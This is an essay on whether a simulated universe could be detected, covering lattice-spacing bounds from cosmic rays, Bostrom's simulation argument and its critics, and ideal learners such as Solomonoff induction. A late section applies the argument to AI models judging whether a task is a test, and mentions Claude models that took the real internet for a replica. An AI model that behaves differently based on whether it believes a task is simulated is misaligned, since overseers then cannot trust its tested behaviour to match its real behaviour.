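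The simplest lattice field belongs to the second case. Comparing its speed with the formula gives 1/*b* = *E*_QG,₂/√12 if the light travelled along an axis and *E*_QG,₂/6 if it travelled along a diagonal. We don't know how a grid would be oriented, so only the weaker value is safe, and it puts 1/*b* above about 1.2 × 10¹¹ GeV. This almost exactly matches the bound from 2012 but is more secure because photons have no known constituents, though it assumes that they follow the simplest rule. Yang, Bi and Yin (2023) analysed the same burst separately in *Constraints on Lorentz invariance violation from the LHAASO observation of GRB 221009A* and found a stronger quadratic limit, which would raise the bound to about 2 × 10¹¹ GeV.

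A different program on the same cubic grid can leave a much larger trace. *Bounds on QCA Lattice Spacing from Data on Lorentz Violation* (Mlodinow and Brun, 2025) studies a quantum cellular automaton, in which a fixed rule updates quantum states at the points of a grid step by step. In this model, the change in the speed of light grows in proportion to the energy. The change is zero along the grid's axes and can be positive or negative in other directions. The much stricter linear limit then applies, so the spacing would have to be roughly the Planck length or less, unless the burst lay in a direction where the effect is small. The two bounds on a cubic grid differ by a factor of about a hundred million depending on the rule, so an inhabitant who doesn't know the rule can't derive a single bound on the spacing from a null result.

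Laboratory experiments also compare the speed of light in different directions, and show that any difference is at most about one part in 10¹⁷ or 10¹⁸. Mlodinow and Brun note that these experiments give weaker bounds on the spacing because their photons have low energies, but the experimenters can choose the directions instead of waiting for a burst.

### The cosmic-ray sky in 2025 and 2026

The data on cosmic rays have improved greatly since 2012, and they show differences between directions. To tell whether a grid could cause these differences, physicists can break the map of the sky into multipoles, which are increasingly fine patterns. Multipole 1, the dipole, is an excess on one side of the sky and a deficit on the other. Multipole 2, the quadrupole, can be an excess along a band around the sky.

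A cubic grid at rest relative to us looks the same in opposite directions, so it can't produce a dipole or any other odd multipole. It can't produce a quadrupole either, because its three axes are equivalent. The first multipole above the monopole that it can produce is ℓ = 4, which is also the pattern in Beane and colleagues' formula for the collisions.

The Pierre Auger Observatory in Argentina, the largest cosmic-ray detector, has found a dipole above 8 × 10¹⁸ eV with a significance of 6.8 standard deviations. *Large-scale anisotropies of ultra-high-energy cosmic rays measured at the Pierre Auger Observatory* (2025) reports that, apart from the dipole, only multipole 17 in one energy range and multipole 8 in another exceeded the level that chance would produce 1% of the time. Multipole 4 did not exceed it in any range. The analysis covered at least 16 multipoles beyond the dipole in at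 least four energy ranges, so one would expect about 0.6 such excesses by chance, and finding two is not surprising.

A joint analysis with the Telescope Array, *New full-sky studies of the distribution of ultra-high-energy cosmic-ray arrival directions* (2025), found a hint of a quadrupole along the plane in which many nearby galaxies lie. *Probing for anisotropies at different angular scales in the arrival directions* (Abdul Halim, Abreu and colleagues, 2026) reported signs of an excess in the Centaurus region above 3.2 × 10¹⁹ eV, in addition to the dipole. The dipole points about 115° away from the centre of the Milky Way, which suggests sources in other galaxies. None of these features has the symmetry of a cubic lattice.

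The drop at the highest energies could also vary with direction. Abdul Halim, Abreu and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Spectrum of Ultra-High Energy Cosmic Rays*, divided about 310,000 events from the Auger observatory into five bands from south to north. Apart from the effect of the dipole, they found no significant difference between the spectra. But each band circles the sky, so averaging over it would blur part of a cubic pattern. A grid should be most visible above 10²⁰ eV, where they note that the combined map from both observatories is so far featureless. With so few events at those energies, a weak pattern could easily go unnoticed.

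Kim reports that the Telescope Array's spectrum of the northern sky differs from Auger's spectrum of the southern sky by 8 standard deviations. In the part of the sky that both observatories can see, the difference falls to 1.8 standard deviations when known regions of excess are left out. Kim concludes that the north really receives a different flux. A cubic grid would not by itself make one half of the sky differ from the other, so a search for evidence of a simulation should not count every violation of symmetry.

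The cause of the drop is also less certain than it seemed in 2012. The Pierre Auger Collaboration (2026) points out in *Bounds on Lorentz invariance violation from muon fluctuations* that the best current models suggest the sources may reach their maximum energy at about the point where collisions with the microwave background become important. The argument for an energy ceiling still holds, because it requires only that the rays exist. But if the drop varied across the sky, differences between sources would be a serious rival explanation.

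The collaboration therefore tested Lorentz invariance in the atmosphere instead, where a cosmic ray sets off a shower of other particles. Neutral pions in the shower normally decay before they hit anything. If a violation made them live longer, they would collide with air, which would produce more muons and make the number of muons vary less from shower to shower. The variation across 281 showers was large enough to exclude all but tiny violations. Beane and colleagues had calculated that very energetic neutral pions would not decay on their grid, but the new limits apply to effects that grow linearly with energy, so they don't translate directly into a spacing for the simplest grid.

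Showers may eventually provide much tighter bounds. In *Constraining Lorentz invariance violation from the depth of air-shower maximum*, Martynenko, Rubtsov and colleagues (2026) studied a quadratic effect of the same form as the one the simplest grid would produce, and estimated that its energy scale must exceed 6.5 × 10¹⁸ GeV. Taken at face value, this would raise the bound on 1/*b* to about 10¹⁸ GeV, ten million times the 2012 figure. They call the work a toy analysis and warn against treating the result as an experimental limit. They also assumed that only photons violate Lorentz invariance, while a grid would affect every particle.

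Neutrinos show no preferred directions either. In *No Flavor Anisotropy in the High-Energy Neutrino Sky Upholds Lorentz Invariance*, Telalovic and Bustamante (2025) searched 7.5 years of data from the IceCube detector for differences across the sky in the mixture of the three neutrino types and found none.

### Discrete without a preferred direction

All these searches look for broken symmetry, but a discrete world need not break it. In causal set theory, an approach to quantum gravity, space-time consists of separate events together with a record of which ones can influence which others. To see whether such a set resembles ordinary space-time, physicists compare it with points scattered at random. The probability of finding *n* points in a region of space-time volume *V* is

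*P*(*n*) = (*ρV*)ⁿ e^(−*ρV*) / *n*!

where *ρ* is the average density. Only the volume appears in the formula, and observers in relative motion agree on volumes in space-time. The scattering process therefore favours no direction or state of motion.

Bombelli, Henson and Sorkin (2006), in *Discreteness without symmetry breaking*, proved that a particular random scattering of points in space-time doesn't pick out a direction either, unlike a spin of a fair wheel of fortune, which always stops at some number. In ordinary space, one can pick out a direction at any point by drawing an arrow to the nearest scattered point. This method fails in space-time because no point is nearest. The relativistic distance between two events on the path of a light ray is zero, however far apart they are, so the region within any small distance of an event stretches endlessly along the paths of light and has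 infinite volume. The probability that it contains no points, e^(−*ρV*), is zero, so there is always a closer one.

The proof also excludes every other rule for deriving a preferred velocity from the points alone. Since the scattering looks statistically the same to all observers, such a rule would have to treat all velocities alike. But relativity allows infinitely many separate, equivalent ranges of velocity. The rule would have to pick from each range with the same positive probability, and these probabilities would add up to more than 1. Dowker and Sorkin (2019), in *Symmetry-breaking and zero-one laws*, later proved that the points cannot single out a lattice either.

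Bombelli and colleagues conclude that discreteness of this kind does not change the relation between energy and momentum. The gamma-ray and cosmic-ray tests would therefore not detect it, however coarse it was by those measures. Evidence for a causal set would hardly change the odds that the world has a programmer, since the physicists who study such sets propose them as the structure of nature, which needs no computer. However, the theorem applies to an endless, flat space-time. The edges of a finite region contain information about direction, so a computer with limited memory could not store a set that strictly meets the theorem's conditions.

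### Discrete and continuous at once

For some worlds, the question of whether they are discrete or continuous may not have a single answer. According to the sampling theorem, which underlies digital music, a continuous signal that contains no frequencies above some limit *W* is fully determined by its values at intervals of *T* = 1/(2*W*). The values in between follow from the formula

*f*(*t*) = Σ *f*(*nT*) · sin(π(*t* − *nT*)/*T*) / (π(*t* − *nT*)/*T*), summed over all whole numbers *n*

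where the fraction counts as 1 at *t* = *nT*. At 44,100 samples a second, for example, a recording can capture every frequency below 22,050 hertz. The samples are not an approximation, since the continuous signal contains nothing that they lack.

Kempf (2010), in *Spacetime could be simultaneously continuous and discrete*, applies the sampling theorem to physics. If the fields of nature had a shortest wavelength, we could describe them on continuous space or on any sufficiently dense set of points, and both descriptions would contain the same information. *A Discrete Analog of General Covariance* (2022) agrees with most of this but argues, I think rightly, that the theorem shows we can represent such physics in both ways, not that space-time itself is both continuous and discrete.

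The sample points don't have to break any symmetry either, because many different grids work equally well. *Lorentz-covariant sampling theory for fields* (2022) extends this to space-time, where the symmetries turn one sampling grid into another and no grid is preferred. However, a shortest wavelength in space alone would differ for observers in relative motion. *Quantum gravity, information theory and the CMB* (2018) acknowledges that such a limit respects relativity only in a four-dimensional formulation.

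Sampling also doesn't make a world digital, because the value at each discrete position is still a number with unlimited digits. A computer would have to round these values, and the rounding could leave traces even if the spacing between samples left none. Beane and colleagues suggest in a footnote that the small but non-zero energy of empty space might be a rounding error that somebody made when entering a zero. They add that nobody can currently test this.

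### How well a computer can imitate a continuum

A world that looks perfectly continuous is not much evidence against a digital origin. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argued that Lorentz invariance almost rules out a simulation, because a grid of bits would not reproduce it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson disagreed in *Your yearly dose of is-the-universe-a-simulation*, and instead criticized the hypothesis as unfalsifiable. Stephen Jordan, Keith Lee and John Preskill showed that a quantum computer can efficiently simulate certain simple quantum field theories on a grid. Aaronson wrote that with a fine enough spacing, nobody could tell the difference.

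Aaronson also cited ideas from quantum gravity which suggest that about 10¹²² quantum bits would be enough to describe the observable universe. An ordinary computer could then simulate it to high precision in about 2 to the power of 10¹²² steps. This number doesn't rule out a simulation, since we know nothing about a simulator's resources, but it does mean that the obstacle is the amount of computation rather than the continuity of space.

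Hossenfelder replied that she had instead meant that a simulation of everything we observe may be possible, but nobody knows how to do it, and people who claim we live in one should first solve that problem. This is a fair demand of anyone who presents the hypothesis as an explanation. The argument is weaker as evidence that no simulation exists, because we can infer little about what others can do from our own failure to write the program.

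Beane and colleagues were more hopeful. They argued that if the simulators' resources are finite, the lattice spacing can't be zero, so the inhabitants can in principle discover the simulators. In practice, though, detecting the energy ceiling of a grid ten times finer would require cosmic rays with ten times the energy, and collisions with the microwave background would remove nearly all of those before they reached us.

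## The simulation argument and the counting of simulated observers

In 2003 Nick Bostrom argued that the probability that we live in a simulation depends on how many people live in simulations. This is the best-known argument for taking the simulation hypothesis seriously, and it does not depend on finding a grid or any other trace of a simulation.

### From a fraction to a credence

Bostrom calls a civilization posthuman once it has developed the technologies that we can already see are physically possible, including extremely powerful computers. Such a civilization could run ancestor simulations, which reproduce its own history, or variations on it, in enough detail for the people inside to be conscious. The argument assumes that consciousness doesn't require a biological brain. It concludes that at least one of three statements is true:

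1. Almost no civilizations at our level reach the posthuman stage.
2. Almost no posthuman civilizations are interested in running ancestor simulations.
3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

Let *f*ₚ be the fraction of civilizations that reach the posthuman stage, *f*ᵢ the fraction of those that are interested, and *N* the average number of ancestor simulations that an interested civilization runs. The fraction of people who live in simulations is then

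*f*_sim = *f*ₚ*f*ᵢ*N* / (*f*ₚ*f*ᵢ*N* + 1)

The 1 stands for a civilization's real history, and *f*ₚ*f*ᵢ*N* is the average number of simulated histories for each real one. Suppose one civilization in a hundred becomes posthuman, and one in a hundred of those is interested:

| Simulations per interested civilization | Simulated histories per real one | Fraction of people in simulations |
|---|---|---|
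| 100 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 99% |

The people in all three rows could have exactly the same experiences. The rows differ only in the number of simulations being run, which nobody inside a simulation can count. Bostrom estimated that a computer built from a single planet could simulate the entire mental history of humankind in one second, using less than a millionth of its processing power. If so, *N* could be so large that the fraction is close to 1 unless *f*ₚ or *f*ᵢ is almost zero.

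To get from this fraction to a credence, or degree of belief, about oneself, Bostrom uses a "bland indifference principle":

P(I live in a simulation | *f*_sim = *x*) = *x*

He supports the principle with the example of a stretch of DNA that has no noticeable effects. If 60% of people carry it, and I know nothing else that bears on whether I do, I should be 60% confident that I carry it. The principle therefore applies only if my observations are equally likely under either answer, a likelihood ratio of 1. Someone who gives a 70% probability to at least one of the first two statements being true must then give about 30% or more to living in a simulation.

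Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, gives the simulation hypothesis a "substantial probability" but no figure. Observations can change that probability by changing our estimate of the count. For example, if humanity came close to technological maturity without meeting any great danger, the first statement would become less likely and the other two more likely. Bostrom puts little weight on reported glitches, because people would hallucinate and misremember in an unsimulated world too. He also sees little reason to expect such advanced simulators to use a grid as crude as the one physicists have looked for in cosmic rays.

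Popular versions of the argument often skip the first two statements. Kipping (2020), in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, combines them into one hypothesis, that nobody ever makes such simulations, and gives it the same prior as the hypothesis that somebody does. Even if simulated worlds then outnumber the real one by a million to one, the probability that ours is simulated is

0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1,000,000/1,000,001 < 0.5

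The ceiling of 50% comes entirely from the even prior. With a 90% prior that somebody makes simulations, the ceiling would be 90%. Kipping also finds that if humanity began to make such simulations, the hypothesis that nobody does would be ruled out and we would very probably be simulated.

### A mistake in the formula

Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011) acknowledge in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument* that the formula can be badly wrong because it treats all civilizations as equally populous. Suppose there are only two civilizations. One dies out after a trillion people have lived. The other becomes posthuman after only a billion people and simulates its history 100 times. Half of the civilizations become posthuman, and all of those are interested in running simulations, so the formula gives 50/51, or 98%. But 100 billion people are simulated and 1,001 billion are real, so the true fraction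 of people who are simulated is about 9%.

One of their two repairs is to assume that the populations do not differ by an astronomical factor. In a worked example, they show that the argument still holds if the populations differ by a factor of up to a million. If civilizations that run simulations have typically had 100 billion people by the time they run them, the others would have to average more than 100 million billion people for the argument to fail. With 20 billion people alive at a time, reaching that total would take about 100 million years.

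The other repair is to count histories using something we know about our place in our own history. We can rank everyone in a history by how close their birth was to the invention of the first one-megahertz processor. Each history with such a processor and enough people contains exactly one person ranked one billionth, however many others live in it. If most such histories are simulated, most people with that rank live in simulations.

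Bostrom and Kulczycki add that this kind of knowledge could also be evidence that we are not in a simulation. We have had such processors for decades and still cannot run ancestor simulations. If we had reason to think that simulators always develop their technology within a year of that processor, and stop any simulation whose inhabitants are much slower, our delay would be evidence that our history is real. We could infer very little from the delay without a premise about the simulators' habits.

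### Whether the argument undermines itself

The estimate of how much a planet-sized computer could do rests on our physics, which rests on our observations. If we live in a simulation, those observations may not describe the world that contains the computer. Birch (2012), in *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism*, develops this worry by arguing that three claims cannot all be true. The first, which Bostrom needs to estimate the number of simulated observers, is that science gives us good evidence about the limits of computation. The second, which he needs for the indifference principle, is that we have no evidence that bears on whether we are simulated, such as evidence that we have real human hands. The third is that we know at least as much about our own bodies as about the limits of computation.

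Bostrom has to claim that we lack evidence about ourselves, because otherwise that evidence should set the probability that we are simulated, and the indifference principle would no longer apply. He also needs evidence about computation to estimate the number of simulated observers. Birch therefore considers whether we could know more about computers than about our own hands.

Simulated people could confidently infer only that somebody was able to run at least one simulation. A machine can't run a program that needs more power than it has, so a fully simulated computer may show a minimum of what the real ones can do. But simulators don't have to simulate the powerful computers that their inhabitants read about. They could give a single observer the experience of reading about them, which would take much less computing power. The physical laws outside the simulation may also be different.

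Birch allows one exception, which comes from the philosopher Adam Elga. If a real person and a simulated one had exactly the same experiences in the same world, neither would know which they were, but both could hold the real person's well-founded beliefs about that world. Ancestor simulations would probably not duplicate anyone so exactly. A weaker likeness would be enough if simulated people could rely on what they learned about computation, but Birch sees no reason to expect that they could.

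Bostrom replies that at least one of the three statements is true whether or not we are in a simulation. If we aren't, our evidence about computers is reliable and the original reasoning applies. If we are, he says, the third statement is true. This works for the FAQ's wording of the third statement, that we almost certainly live in a simulation, but not for the original wording, that nearly everyone like us does. The simulators might, as Birch suggests, need a computer the size of a galaxy to simulate one person, so we could be in a simulation even if most people like us are not.

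The reply therefore saves a weaker conclusion, and Birch argues that no particular credence follows from it. He changes the DNA example so that only people without the sequence can rely on being told the true percentage of carriers. Suppose the true share is equally likely to be 60% or 10%, and a laboratory tells non-carriers the truth but gives each carrier a figure picked at random from ten, including 60%. Someone who hears "60%" has about a 15% chance of being a carrier. If the laboratory instead tells every carrier "60%", the chance is about 64%.

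The simulation argument depends on how often simulators show people a world in which computing seems to take few resources. They would do so regularly if computing took few resources in their own world and they were reproducing their past. If they made up worlds for other reasons, we can't say how often they would do so. The argument therefore needs an assumption about the channel through which simulated people learn physics, and Birch seems right that counting simulations can't supply it.

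Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, extends the doubt to memory. Simulators who can fake a world can also fake a past, so anyone who seriously suspects a simulation should also distrust the memory of having checked the argument a moment ago. He has doubts about the count too, since it's unclear to him why anybody would run huge numbers of complete and deceptive worlds for research or for fun. He also expects experience to depend on physical details of the brain, such as the exact timing of its large-scale electrical rhythms. If he is right, conscious software would be hard to make, and *N* might be small even for a civilization with enormous computers.

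### Which picture of the world the argument starts from

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two kinds of simulation argument that are easy to confuse. One starts from our standard picture of the world, including its likely future, and argues that we can't tell where in that picture we are. Suppose ten people wake up in identical white rooms and learn that nine of them are simulated. With nothing else to go on, each should be about 90% confident of being simulated. But if they learn that all the simulated people have tentacles, those who see ordinary arms can conclude they are real.

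Our own situation is more like the second version than it seems. In the standard picture, our descendants would reconstruct their past from incomplete records, so they would get many details wrong, such as which books stood on a particular shelf. Nobody in the simulations would see the books that were really there, so a person who sees them is the original. As a proof that one isn't simulated, this feels like a trick, and Carlsmith agrees that it fails against the best version of the argument. But it does show that the standard picture alone doesn't make us indistinguishable from the simulated people.

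The better version compares whole possible worlds in which somebody sees exactly those books, without assuming the standard picture. In some, that person lives in an original history, while in others, built in much the same way, the person lives in a simulation that contains the same shelf. If both kinds of world were about equally probable before we looked, we should take the simulated ones seriously. This version avoids the odd mixture of trust and doubt that Birch objects to, but Carlsmith remains wary of it because it depends on judging which worlds are similar enough to deserve similar priors.

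In *On whether we're living in a simulation*, Aaronson argues that a computer inside our universe can only simulate something smaller, in the sense of needing fewer bits and operations. If somebody is simulating us, their universe is presumably larger than the one we see, so they aren't our descendants. Aaronson compares the original argument to sawing off the branch one is sitting on. The argument covers only simulations inside a universe the size of ours, and he thinks it should also cover larger universes that might contain ours. That requires a prior over our place in a possibly infinite chain of simulations, and Aaronson doubts that we have one.

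Wolpert (2024), in *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis*, proves that the universes he studies cannot all have the same probability. They form an infinite list, and their probabilities must add up to one. If each had the same positive probability, the total would be infinite, and if each had probability zero, the total would be zero.

Bostrom has an answer to part of this. If there are infinitely many simulated and unsimulated people, their ratio is undefined, but one can draw a sphere around the computer that runs our simulation, calculate the fraction of people inside who are simulated, and see what value it approaches as the sphere grows. This gives a fraction within one infinite world, but not the probability of that world compared with others.

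### Real tables and the word "vat"

David Chalmers, who puts the probability that we live in a simulation at about 25%, accepts that observation couldn't rule out a perfect one. But he denies that its inhabitants would be badly mistaken about their surroundings. A table in a simulation would still have legs and hold up plates. If physics rests on computation, the table would be made of bits at the deepest level, much as ours is made of atoms. The inhabitants would be right that tables exist, even though they would be wrong about what tables are ultimately made of.

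Chalmers's view weakens one part of Birch's objection. If simulated people have real hands, my belief that I have hands isn't evidence against a simulation, and the indifference principle looks safer. But even if simulated physics is real in Chalmers's sense, it can still be a poor guide to the machines running the simulation, so the difficulty with counting simulated observers remains.

On a panel that Aaronson describes, he and Chalmers also disagreed about whether it means anything to ask if we are in a simulation when no observation could bear on the answer. Chalmers pointed out that if we ran a simulation ourselves, it would plainly be true that its inhabitants were in one, even if they could never find out. Aaronson would only call the question "pre-meaningful", his own term for questions whose meaning someone still has to explain to him.

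Hilary Putnam argued in 1981 that a word refers to something only if its user has the right causal connection with that thing. An ant that traces Churchill's profile in the sand by chance has not drawn Churchill, because it has no such connection with him. Putnam applied this to a brain that has spent its whole life in a vat, attached to a computer, in a universe that contains only such brains and their machinery. The brain has never seen a vat or talked to anyone who has. Its word "vat" refers at most to the vat-like images in its experience, or to whatever in the program produces them.

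If that brain thinks "I am a brain in a vat", the thought is therefore false, because the brain isn't in one of the vats its word refers to. The thought is also false for a person who isn't in a vat, so Putnam concluded that nobody can truly think it. The argument depends on a theory of reference that some philosophers reject, and it doesn't apply to somebody whom scientists put in a vat last week, since that person learned the word from real vats. It also doesn't rule out facts about the lifelong brain's situation that the brain has no words for.

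### Energy, proof and self-simulation

Two papers from 2025 argue on physical or logical grounds that we can't be living in a simulation. Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, calculates how much energy a simulation would take. The calculation relies on the holographic principle, according to which the information in a region can't exceed roughly one bit per tiny unit of its surface area, and on the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. The observable universe doesn't contain enough energy to simulate another like it down to the Planck length. Just starting a simulation of the Earth at that resolution would require converting all the stars of a typical globular cluster into energy, and each further time step would take about as much again.

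Vazza then considers a coarser simulation of Earth. Very energetic neutrinos from distant galaxies pass through the entire planet and reach a detector at the South Pole, so he argues that the simulation must be fine enough everywhere to reproduce their behavior. Setting up that version would take only as much energy as the sun radiates in two minutes, but he concludes that no computer could run it fast enough.

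These results assume that the host's universe has the same physics as ours, and Vazza says that a universe with very different properties might be able to run the simulation. Bostrom could not simply appeal to such a universe, because his own estimate of what posthumans can do uses our physics. His better reply is that the simulators need not simulate a whole planet, only what people and their instruments would notice. They could fill in a neutrino reading when somebody looks at the detector. Vazza's case is strong against a faithful copy of the Earth but much weaker against a simulation of this kind. *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis* similarly argues that his calculation is impressive but does not address Bostrom's basic premise.

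Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) argue in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* that the universe can't be a simulation. They rely on Gödel's theorem that if a program can list a consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic, some true statements can't be proved from those axioms. They treat a future theory of quantum gravity as such a set and conclude that no algorithm can capture every physical truth. They infer that nature must include something non-algorithmic, which they describe as a "truth predicate" outside the theory, and that a simulation couldn't reproduce it because any simulation would be algorithmic.

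Proving every truth about a system is much harder than running it. *Provability vs. Execution*, a short comment by Redden (2025), illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid whose cells live or die at each step according to how many of their neighbours are alive. No algorithm can determine for every starting pattern whether it will ever settle down, yet a cheap laptop can always calculate the next step. The same applies to an example that Faizal and colleagues use. No general method can determine whether any given quantum material has an energy gap above its lowest state, but the material can change from one moment to the next without a solution to that problem.

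Their conclusion would follow only if determining nature's next state required settling an undecidable question, and there is no evidence that it does. The conclusion would also require the host's computer to be no more powerful in principle than ours. Aaronson had already pointed out that a universe with uncomputable physics could be running inside a larger one whose physics is also uncomputable.

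Wolpert, by contrast, states his assumptions about physics explicitly and doesn't claim that our universe meets them. The first is that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can calculate everything a universe does. The second is that a universe can contain a computer that can run any program and whose memory can grow without limit. He proves that a universe with the second property can simulate any universe with the first. A universe with both can simulate itself, including the computer running the simulation.

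The proof that a computer can simulate its own universe, including itself, uses a theorem by Stephen Kleene which implies that a program can obtain a complete description of itself and compute with it. The simulated computer must then simulate another, and so on, but the program doesn't have to store this endless series in advance because it works out each further stage of its universe's history as it runs. Aaronson's point that a simulated universe must be smaller than the one simulating it still seems right for a computer with a fixed amount of memory, but it isn't logically necessary.

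Self-simulation would also cause a problem for counting observers. The people in the simulation would have exactly the same past and future as the people running it. Wolpert argues that it would be meaningless to ask which group is "really us". If so, there is no fact for the indifference principle to assign a probability to, even though an outsider could count two groups of people.

Wolpert also shows that many questions about which programs simulate which universes are undecidable, so no general method could answer them all. A host could run a simulation in encrypted form, so that even someone with full access to the computer would need the key to see what was happening in the simulation.

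### The same count for an AI

For an AI model that works with tools, a smaller version of Bostrom's question is whether its current task is simulated. Here the fraction can be an actual frequency, such as the share of sessions that are tests. A developer that keeps records could tell the model how many of its training episodes took place in simulated settings. The developer could also check whether about nine in ten of the episodes that the model rates as 90% likely to be simulated actually were. Wolpert notes that nobody can check a probability about our universe this way.

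The objections to Bostrom's argument also have less force here. Birch's conflict hardly arises, because a model knows about computers from text that people wrote about real ones, and a simulated task does not make that text wrong. Putnam's argument also has little force if a model's words "server" and "simulation" keep the meanings they had for the people who wrote the text, although philosophers disagree about whether they do. The indifference principle needs no special defence for an episode picked at random from the training records, because a model that knows only what fraction of those episodes are simulated should use that fraction as its probability.

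The fraction describes only training. Developers choose simulated settings because they can reset them thousands of times and a model can't harm anyone in them, but customers mostly want real work done. Suppose 98% of a model's security exercises in training were simulated, while only 10% of the security tasks that customers later give it are. The model then finds evidence that is 20 times as likely in a real system as in a simulated one. It would still put the probability of a simulation at about 71% if it started from the training figure, compared with about 0.6% if it started from the figure for customers' tasks. The Claude models that took the real internet for a replica may have made a mistake of this kind.

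Counting every episode in the model's existence doesn't solve the problem. If a model goes through 10 million simulated episodes in training and then a billion real sessions with users, the simulated share of its episodes falls from 100% on the day of its release to about 1% in the end. The model can't learn in training how much people will use it afterwards, so a developer would have to supply current figures, for instance in the operator's prompt.

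Such figures would also have to be specific. A model asked to break into a server can infer little from a rate for all sessions, most of which might be ordinary conversations. The rate also depends on who is asking, because a criminal has a reason to describe a real target as a practice machine. If the developer has published the model's weights, strangers can run copies without telling anybody, and then even the developer no longer knows the count.

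## Ideal learners and observers that are part of their world

Better instruments, more computing power or more careful reasoning would have helped most of the learners described so far. But some things would stay hidden even from a learner with no limit on any of the three. The simplest examples involve machines with a button and a light.

### Sealed machines

In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore asked what experimenters can find out about a sealed machine by pressing its buttons and watching its output. The machine is always in one of a finite number of internal states. Its current state determines whether a light is on, and that state together with the button pressed determines the next state.

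Suppose two machines each have one button and one light. The first has two states, and each press switches it between them. Its light is on in only one state. The second has four states arranged in a ring, and each press moves it to the next. Its light is on in every second state. If both start with the light off, both show off, on, off, on, and so on forever, so the likelihood ratio between them stays at 1 however many times an experimenter presses the button. The experimenter can infer the smallest machine that behaves this way, which has two states, but not whether the actual machine has two states or four, or whether it is made of gears or transistors.

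Experimenters cannot identify even the smallest machine from its behavior without assuming a limit on its size. A machine with a little over a million states could switch its light on and off for a million presses and then leave it on. Moore showed that for any experiment on any machine, some other machine would have given the same results but would behave differently under further tests. But if the experimenters know that a one-button machine has at most *n* states, 2*n* presses are enough to predict all its later behavior.

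Moore also found a machine whose states all matter to its behaviour but whose starting state may be impossible to discover. It has two buttons:

| State | Light | Next state after button 0 | Next state after button 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | off | D | C |
| B | off | A | C |
| C | off | D | D |
| D | on | B | B |

Suppose the experimenters have this table and the light is off, so the machine is in A, B or C. Button 0 turns the light on if the state was A or C, but it sends both to D, so later presses can't tell them apart. Button 1 distinguishes C from the other two, but sends both A and B to C. If the machine started in A, either button destroys the information needed to identify that state. *Inexhaustible uncertainty* compares this to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which limits how precisely anyone can know both the position and the velocity of an electron. With two copies of the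 machine in the same state, the experimenters could press a different button on each and always identify the starting state. With one copy, they know the present state after a single press but may never learn the starting state.

Programs in general have no fixed number of states, which makes them harder to learn. In 1967 E. Mark Gold considered a learner that sees examples of input and output one at a time and may guess wrongly any finite number of times before it settles on the right function. He proved that no algorithm can do this for every function that a program can compute. Papazov and Flammarion (2025) show in *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* that an algorithm can succeed if each example comes with a rough upper bound on the computing time. The algorithm then learns which function the program computes, but not how the program computes it. They note that a learner can infer a system's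 internal computation from its outward behaviour only if it knows the system's architecture in advance.

### A prediction from every program

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal learner that considers every program at once. It receives the world as a string of bits and tries to predict the next one. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, describes a simple version. Choose a programming language and give each program of ℓ bits the weight 2^−ℓ, so that every additional bit halves the weight, with the language designed so that all the weights add up to 1. Whenever a bit arrives, strike out the programs that would not have printed it. Then:

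P(next bit is 1) = weight of surviving programs that print 1 next / weight of surviving programs that print another bit

Suppose the data are 01010101 and only two programs fit them, a 10-bit program that prints 01 forever and a 15-bit program that prints 01 four times and then only 1s. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/32,768, so the learner gives odds of 32 to 1, or a probability of about 97%, that the next bit is 0.

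This learner predicts well because each time its favoured guess is wrong, it loses at least half of the surviving weight. If a program of ℓ bits produces the data, the learner never eliminates that program, so the surviving weight never falls below 2^−ℓ. The weight starts at 1, so the learner can guess wrong at most ℓ times. In a world generated by a 1,000-bit program, it makes at most 1,000 wrong guesses, however long it runs. For worlds that contain chance, Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the learner's probabilities converge to the true ones, provided a program can compute the true probabilities.

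No computer can carry out this procedure, because no general method can determine which programs will ever print another bit. Its defenders use it as a standard for judging practical methods. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) discusses its value as a "gold standard". *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) questions its supposed benefits, including a foundation for Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations.

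### Which machine runs the winning program

A program's length depends on the language. But if two languages, U and V, can both express every program, somebody can write an interpreter in U that runs programs written in V. Let *K*(*x*) be the length of the shortest program that prints the string *x*, and let the interpreter have *c* bits. Then for every *x*:

*K*_U(*x*) ≤ *K*_V(*x*) + *c*

This is the invariance theorem. The number *c* depends on the two languages but not on the data, so the weights that two such learners give to any string differ by at most a constant factor. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), theorists have therefore considered the choice of language mostly unimportant.

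That is reasonable if there is a great deal of data. An interpreter of 1,000 bits adds at most 1,000 wrong guesses. But on a short string, the same interpreter allows a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, which can outweigh everything the learner has seen. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites a result by Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter that, for an ideal learner that also acts, any behavior counts as optimal given a suitable choice of language.

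Suppose the winning program, W, simulates a world and prints what a camera in it would record. Very different devices could run W and produce the same bits, so the learner predicts well without determining what runs W, or whether anything does. The formalism does not settle this either. It uses Turing machines, but *Realism about the external world* points out that they are only mathematical ingredients, and that other definitions of the same probabilities do not mention them.

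The learner also considers programs that do specify a device. One of them simulates a particular processor running W. It prints the same bits as W, so neither program is ever ruled out and the odds between them never change. If a description of the processor takes 200 bits, those odds are 2²⁰⁰ to 1 in favour of plain W. They come from the difference in program length and not from any observation, so they aren't evidence against a host. In a language with that processor built in, the program would need no description of it, and W's advantage would disappear.

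If a device leaves marks in the data, such as the rounding errors of a certain number format, the ideal learner would find the pattern after a limited number of wrong guesses, though several chips may produce the same pattern.

### A learner outside its world

In Solomonoff's scheme, the learner and the world are separate, and a channel between them carries one bit at a time. Real learners, however, are physical objects inside the world they observe. Researchers in agent foundations, the study of idealized models of reasoning and action, call the problem of how a learner should reason about a world that contains it and runs its computations naturalized induction.

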